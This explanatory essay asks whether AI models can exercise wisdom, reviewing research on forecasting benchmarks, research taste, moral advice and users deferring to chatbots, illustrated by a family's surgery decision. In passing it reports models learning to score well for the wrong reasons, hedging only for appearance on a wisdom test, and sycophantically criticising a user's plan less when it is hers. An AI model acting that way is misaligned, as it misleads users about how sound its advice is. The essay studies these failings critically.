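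Peschl, Wagenender and colleagues, in *Can we Expect AI to be Wise?* (2025), add that wisdom needs a body. They draw on a school of cognitive science that traces thinking to a living creature's interaction with its surroundings. A model has access to the world only through documents and images that people have made, and nothing that happens to the father can change it the way nursing him might change his daughter. They also argue that models extrapolate from the past and so can't deal with anything really new. That claim is harder to defend now that models have solved major open problems in mathematics. They surveyed people about when they experienced "resonance", a responsive relationship with the world, but the answers add little support because they can't show that wisdom depends on resonance.

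How much these arguments matter depends on what having a stake is supposed to do. If caring about the father makes a doctor notice that his record is wrong, testers can check whether models notice such things, and a model that did would have made up for not caring. But caring may matter even if it doesn't change the advice. The father may want the decision to come from people who will visit him afterwards, which is a good reason for the family to decide but doesn't show that the chatbot's advice is bad. Having a lot to lose can also cloud people's thinking, as Solomon's paradox suggests.

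### How might developers build a wiser model?

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) treats wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that calculation can't solve. These include problems where the values at stake share no common scale, where the choice changes what the person wants, or where nobody can list the possible outcomes. The father's decision has at least the first two features, because he has to weigh independence against time, and a year in a care home might change how he feels about living in one.

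*Object-level strategies* deal with the problem itself. They include rules of thumb, such as "avoid the worst outcome", and stories about how events might unfold. *Metacognitive strategies* manage the object-level ones. They include finding missing information, choosing between conflicting rules, and checking whether the result makes sense. In one of the paper's examples, a world-class cardiologist consults a junior colleague who knows more about a patient's history. She had to see that "trust your own judgement" was the wrong rule for this patient, which she couldn't work out from her knowledge of hearts.

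Johnson and colleagues think models are especially weak at this second kind of thinking. Much of their evidence comes from models released in 2024 or earlier, which often invented answers when they should have abstained. Newer models reason for much longer before answering, but even leading ones still often guess rather than abstain.

Ordinary training rewards a model's output, so a model may learn to score well for the wrong reasons. Johnson and colleagues suggest training a model first to recognise when a situation calls for a strategy such as humility, and then to apply it. Alternatively, developers could train a model to explain its choice of strategy along with its answer. They could also add checkpoints that make a model stop and reconsider, or seek outside verification, when its confidence falls too low. Grossmann, who co-led the work, says in Warwick Business School's *Coding wisdom*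 that breaking wisdom into specific strategies can provide "a concrete roadmap".

One proposed test for wisdom would start from the dilemmas psychologists use to measure wise reasoning in people. Researchers would write new and more detailed versions, and human raters would score the model's reasoning as well as its choice. Other models could do the scoring if their scores matched the humans'. Some dilemmas would be ones an AI agent might face itself, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request.

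A model could do well on such a test by writing "I may be wrong" and mentioning everyone's point of view, even if neither affected its recommendation. Testers could check for this by changing the facts. For example, if the surgeon's scan removes the main uncertainty, a model whose hedging reflects what it doesn't know should hedge less.

It is also unclear where a wise machine would get good aims. Johnson and colleagues would rather train models in the right strategies than in the "right" values, because people disagree about values and may later change their minds. But a strategy such as seeing another person's point of view can also serve bad aims, as when a nephew schemes against his uncle. They also observe that people with wise metacognition tend to care more about the common good, and suggest that wise AI might too. People need one another's goodwill, however, so this pattern may not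 carry over to programs.

Some companies say their models already do part of this. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, the model fills in routine gaps, asks questions when the answer could change the outcome, and waits for the user on "consequential decisions". This resembles what the cardiologist did, though it is the company's own description of its product. The model also has to decide which decisions are consequential, and the date of the operation could be a routine detail or what matters most to the father.

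### Forecasts, where the outcome settles who was right

The best evidence that models can already match good human judges comes from forecasting. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares models with *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench takes some questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and generates others from databases such as financial records.

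The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If you give an event an 80% chance and it happens, you score (1 - 0.8)², or 0.04. If it doesn't happen, you score 0.64. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* found that superforecasters led the best models by 0.017 points, about as much as the models improve in a year. The institute projected that models would catch up in November 2026, give or take about a year. By July, it had concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that they probably already had. That month, Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters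 Are Here* that the very best human forecasters were still slightly ahead, but he expected parity in about six months.

Good Judgment, a firm that employs superforecasters and so has an interest in the result, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. The newest models and the original superforecasters have answered none of the same questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), the firm put the scores on market questions at about 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI, roughly the difference between always giving 80% and always giving 76% to the outcome that occurred. The firm also notes that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters' median on a preliminary table in March, but only one remained there in April.

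*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, found that tests of parity between AI forecasters and superforecasters had not been rigorous enough to rule out statistical noise or *leakage*, in which a model has access to information from after the event. Parity is also hard to establish because a test that finds no difference may be too weak to detect one. The evidence indicates that the best AI forecasters are close to superforecasters, but not that they are better.

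Some of this skill may come from other people. According to *The copier line*, 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse on market questions than the market price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. Anyone who copied the price would therefore have outscored most of them without exercising any judgement.

Forecasting tests also don't measure the ability to choose a question, because somebody else has already decided what to ask and what will count as an answer. A model might estimate the father's chance of living at home a year after surgery as well as any doctor could. That would be valuable, but the model's Brier score wouldn't help his daughter decide whether to ask about his living at home or about the wedding.

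### Choosing which research is worth doing

Researchers face a similar choice when they decide which project deserves a year of work, and they call skill at making it *research taste*. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Working alone, ten researchers scored proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher felt strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with that person would prefer the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time.

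The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time. The other 18 were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Even the 60% could be partly luck, because if 19 models guessed at random on 92 pairs, at least one would score that well about half the time. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer, and rose similarly when it scored proposals one at a time, which is some evidence against luck. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

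Fable 5 did much worse when the two proposals answered the same research question. It got 69% right on the 74 pairs that answered different questions, and its overall score of 60% implies that it got only about a quarter right on the 18 pairs that answered the same one. Models tended to prefer whichever proposal answered the stated question more directly, although they had been told not to focus on this. Baig and colleagues found that models did 17 points better on the same-question pairs when they couldn't see the question. The models had information about both proposals but gave too much weight to the wrong feature, which is a failure of judgement in the sense of deciding what matters.

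A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers could discuss their scores and the models couldn't. Baig accepted that it might be fairer to say models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Overall, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time before discussion, which is close to chance, and 49% afterwards. But on judgements that researchers felt strongly confident in, agreement rose from 59% to 68%. The samples are small, but discussion may have done more to help researchers know which of their judgements to trust than to help them judge proposals, as Johnson and colleagues' account of metacognition would suggest.

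Experts can also agree and be wrong. Nobody carried out the 92 pairs of projects to see which project in each pair turned out better. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which measures how well models anticipate the research that people go on to publish, warns that a high score doesn't imply better research. A model could lose points for proposing a good idea that everyone else overlooked. However, experts who didn't know which ideas came from AI rated the AI's unmatched proposals as less feasible than unmatched human papers, so originality probably doesn't explain all of the gap.

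Models do much better at working out how to answer a question that someone else has chosen. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts fixed research problems and measured how much computing their experiments used to reach a given score. A model that matched the expert with half as much computing would count as having twice the taste. On this measure, the best models' taste has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If we ignore how much computing was used and compare only final scores with the expert's, the doubling time is about 15 months, with no sign of acceleration.

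Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found the same divide in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. In Aristotle's terms, the models seem to have more craft than wisdom about what to use it for.

### How good is a model's moral advice?

Moral advice has no outcome to score it against, and experts often disagree about it, so researchers have asked people to rate it. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with answers from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. American participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

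This shows that people like the advice, which matters if they would otherwise have nobody to ask, but it doesn't show that the advice is better. Readers may have responded to its tone, just as longer explanations can make people more confident in wrong answers. They were also judging advice on other people's dilemmas, so they never had to live with the result.

Good advice shouldn't depend on how someone phrases the question. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and received arguments sometimes for and sometimes against. The advice still influenced participants' judgements, and they underestimated how much.

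Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found a more systematic problem. Most of the models they tested leaned towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas, so their advice could flip with the wording. Such a model might answer "no" both when the woman asked whether her father should have the operation and when she asked whether he should refuse it. The models also favoured inaction more strongly than people did.

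All these studies used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may be more stable. In Vardi and Sedoc's more recent test, repeating or rewording a question still changed a quarter of GPT-5.6 Sol's recommendations, but most of the questions weren't moral ones. Stability is also only a minimum requirement, since a model that always told adult children to defer to their parents would be stable but often wrong.

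### What happens when people hand over decisions?

Sharma and colleagues checked 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for signs that people were handing their judgement to Claude, as well as for distorted beliefs. They call someone *disempowered* in a situation to the extent that the person has false beliefs about it, judges it by values that aren't their own, or acts against their values. Someone's true values are rarely clear from a conversation, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment.

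One Claude model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which users had malicious aims. A stronger model then rated the rest, using a scale for value judgements.

| Potential for distorting value judgements | What happens in the conversation |
|---|---|
| None | Claude offers several perspectives and helps users clarify their own values |
| Mild | Users occasionally ask for Claude's opinion but stay in charge |
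| Moderate | Users regularly treat Claude as the arbiter of right and wrong |
| Severe | Users systematically hand over their moral judgement |

Severe potential for each kind of disempowerment appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential was most common where people were making personal decisions. It appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but under 1% of those about software development.

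These figures depend on automatic ratings, and the check on those ratings was fairly lenient. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. But the scale has only four levels, so a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

In some conversations of 50 to more than 100 exchanges, people asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and apparently sent them with few changes. Some later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that people had acted against their values in about one in 5,600 conversations, and found no cases in which someone's value judgements had become distorted. But they relied on signs such as regret, which a person who had come to share Claude's values would not feel. People who do regret a decision may also never return to tell the chatbot.

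Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. These ratings came from people who chose to leave feedback, usually before they could know how things would turn out. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the ratings may reveal a weakness in training on short-term preferences, which is also seen in sycophancy, but also that people may really want to defer. Such conversations became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why, and the mix of people leaving feedback may have changed.

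The study measures how much people relied on Claude for their values, not whether its advice was bad. The researchers think people have to discover their values for themselves, so an AI that replaces a user's value judgements with its own risks disempowering the user, even if its advice is well-intentioned. But if the woman's brother wanted their father to have surgery mainly to avoid paying for care, a good friend might tell him he was being selfish. A chatbot that told him the same might be right, even if this worried the researchers.

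### Asking for options, criticism or a verdict

The woman can use a chatbot without asking it to decide. She could ask what options she has missed, or ask for criticism of the choice she is leaning towards. She could also ask it for a verdict on what to do.

Unless she can assess the reasons behind a verdict, she has to rely on the adviser's judgement. But an adviser with poor judgement can still raise a good objection. If the chatbot points out that recovery may take longer than six weeks and her father could miss the wedding, she can ask the surgeon whether that is true and her father how much it matters. She can do this whether or not the chatbot weighed the point sensibly or cares about the wedding. Smith's and Vallor's arguments therefore count most against relying on verdicts. Poor judgement does less harm in criticism, although a chatbot that raises 20 trivial objections leaves her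 to find the one that matters.

Sycophancy is a problem here, since a model may criticise a plan less if she presents it as her own. She could present the plan as someone else's, or ask separately for the best case for surgery and the best case against it. Asking for only one case would be risky, as Velez and colleagues' open persuasion experiment suggests.

A list of options can influence her decision, even though asking for one seems to leave her the most control. If the chatbot offers surgery now, surgery later or no surgery, she may not think of a stair lift and a daily carer. She is also less likely to notice a missing option than a bad argument, because nothing on the screen points to it. Asking the father what he would do if surgery didn't exist might reveal more than asking the chatbot for a longer list.

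It is sometimes sensible to ask a model for a verdict. People with little time and little at stake can let a chatbot choose a restaurant. Enoch's argument for deferring would also apply to a model with a good record on a certain kind of decision, if other people would suffer from the user's mistakes. Models can build such a record where outcomes are clear, as forecasting shows, but nobody has a comparable record of their decisions about frail parents.

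### Can you recognise good advice without good judgement?

People with poor judgement need advice most, but they may be the least able to tell good advice from bad. Plato raised a version of this problem in the *Charmides*, where Socrates doubts that anyone but a doctor can tell a real doctor from a fake one.

It is often easier to recognise a good idea than to think of one. Aristotle quotes the poet Hesiod, who ranked people who work everything out for themselves highest, but also praised those who listen to good advice. Even if the woman would never have thought of a stair lift, she might see at once why her father would prefer it. This ability is less help when the advice depends on a value she hasn't thought about, or when a bad argument sounds as sensible as a good one.

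How much judgement she needs also depends on how bad the bad advisers are. Suppose she would get 70% of hard decisions right by herself, one adviser gets 90% right and another gets 60%. If she picks the better adviser with probability *q* and follows the advice, she will be right with probability

0.9*q* + 0.6(1 - *q*) = 0.6 + 0.3*q*.

This is more than 70% whenever *q* is above one third, so she would gain even if she picked an adviser by tossing a coin. If the worse adviser is right only 40% of the time, she has to pick the better one more than 60% of the time to gain, which takes some judgement. A chatbot that always agreed with her would be right in 70% of cases. Following it wouldn't change her accuracy, but it would probably make her much more confident when she was wrong.

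She can't easily estimate these percentages for decisions about how to live, and her own satisfaction is a doubtful guide, given which conversations Claude's users rated highly. But she doesn't have to assess the advice alone. The surgeon can check its medical claims, and her brother may notice that the advice fits what she already wanted. Her father may be no better than she is at judging advice in general, but if the recommendation assumes that he would rather die than live in a care home, he can say whether that is true.
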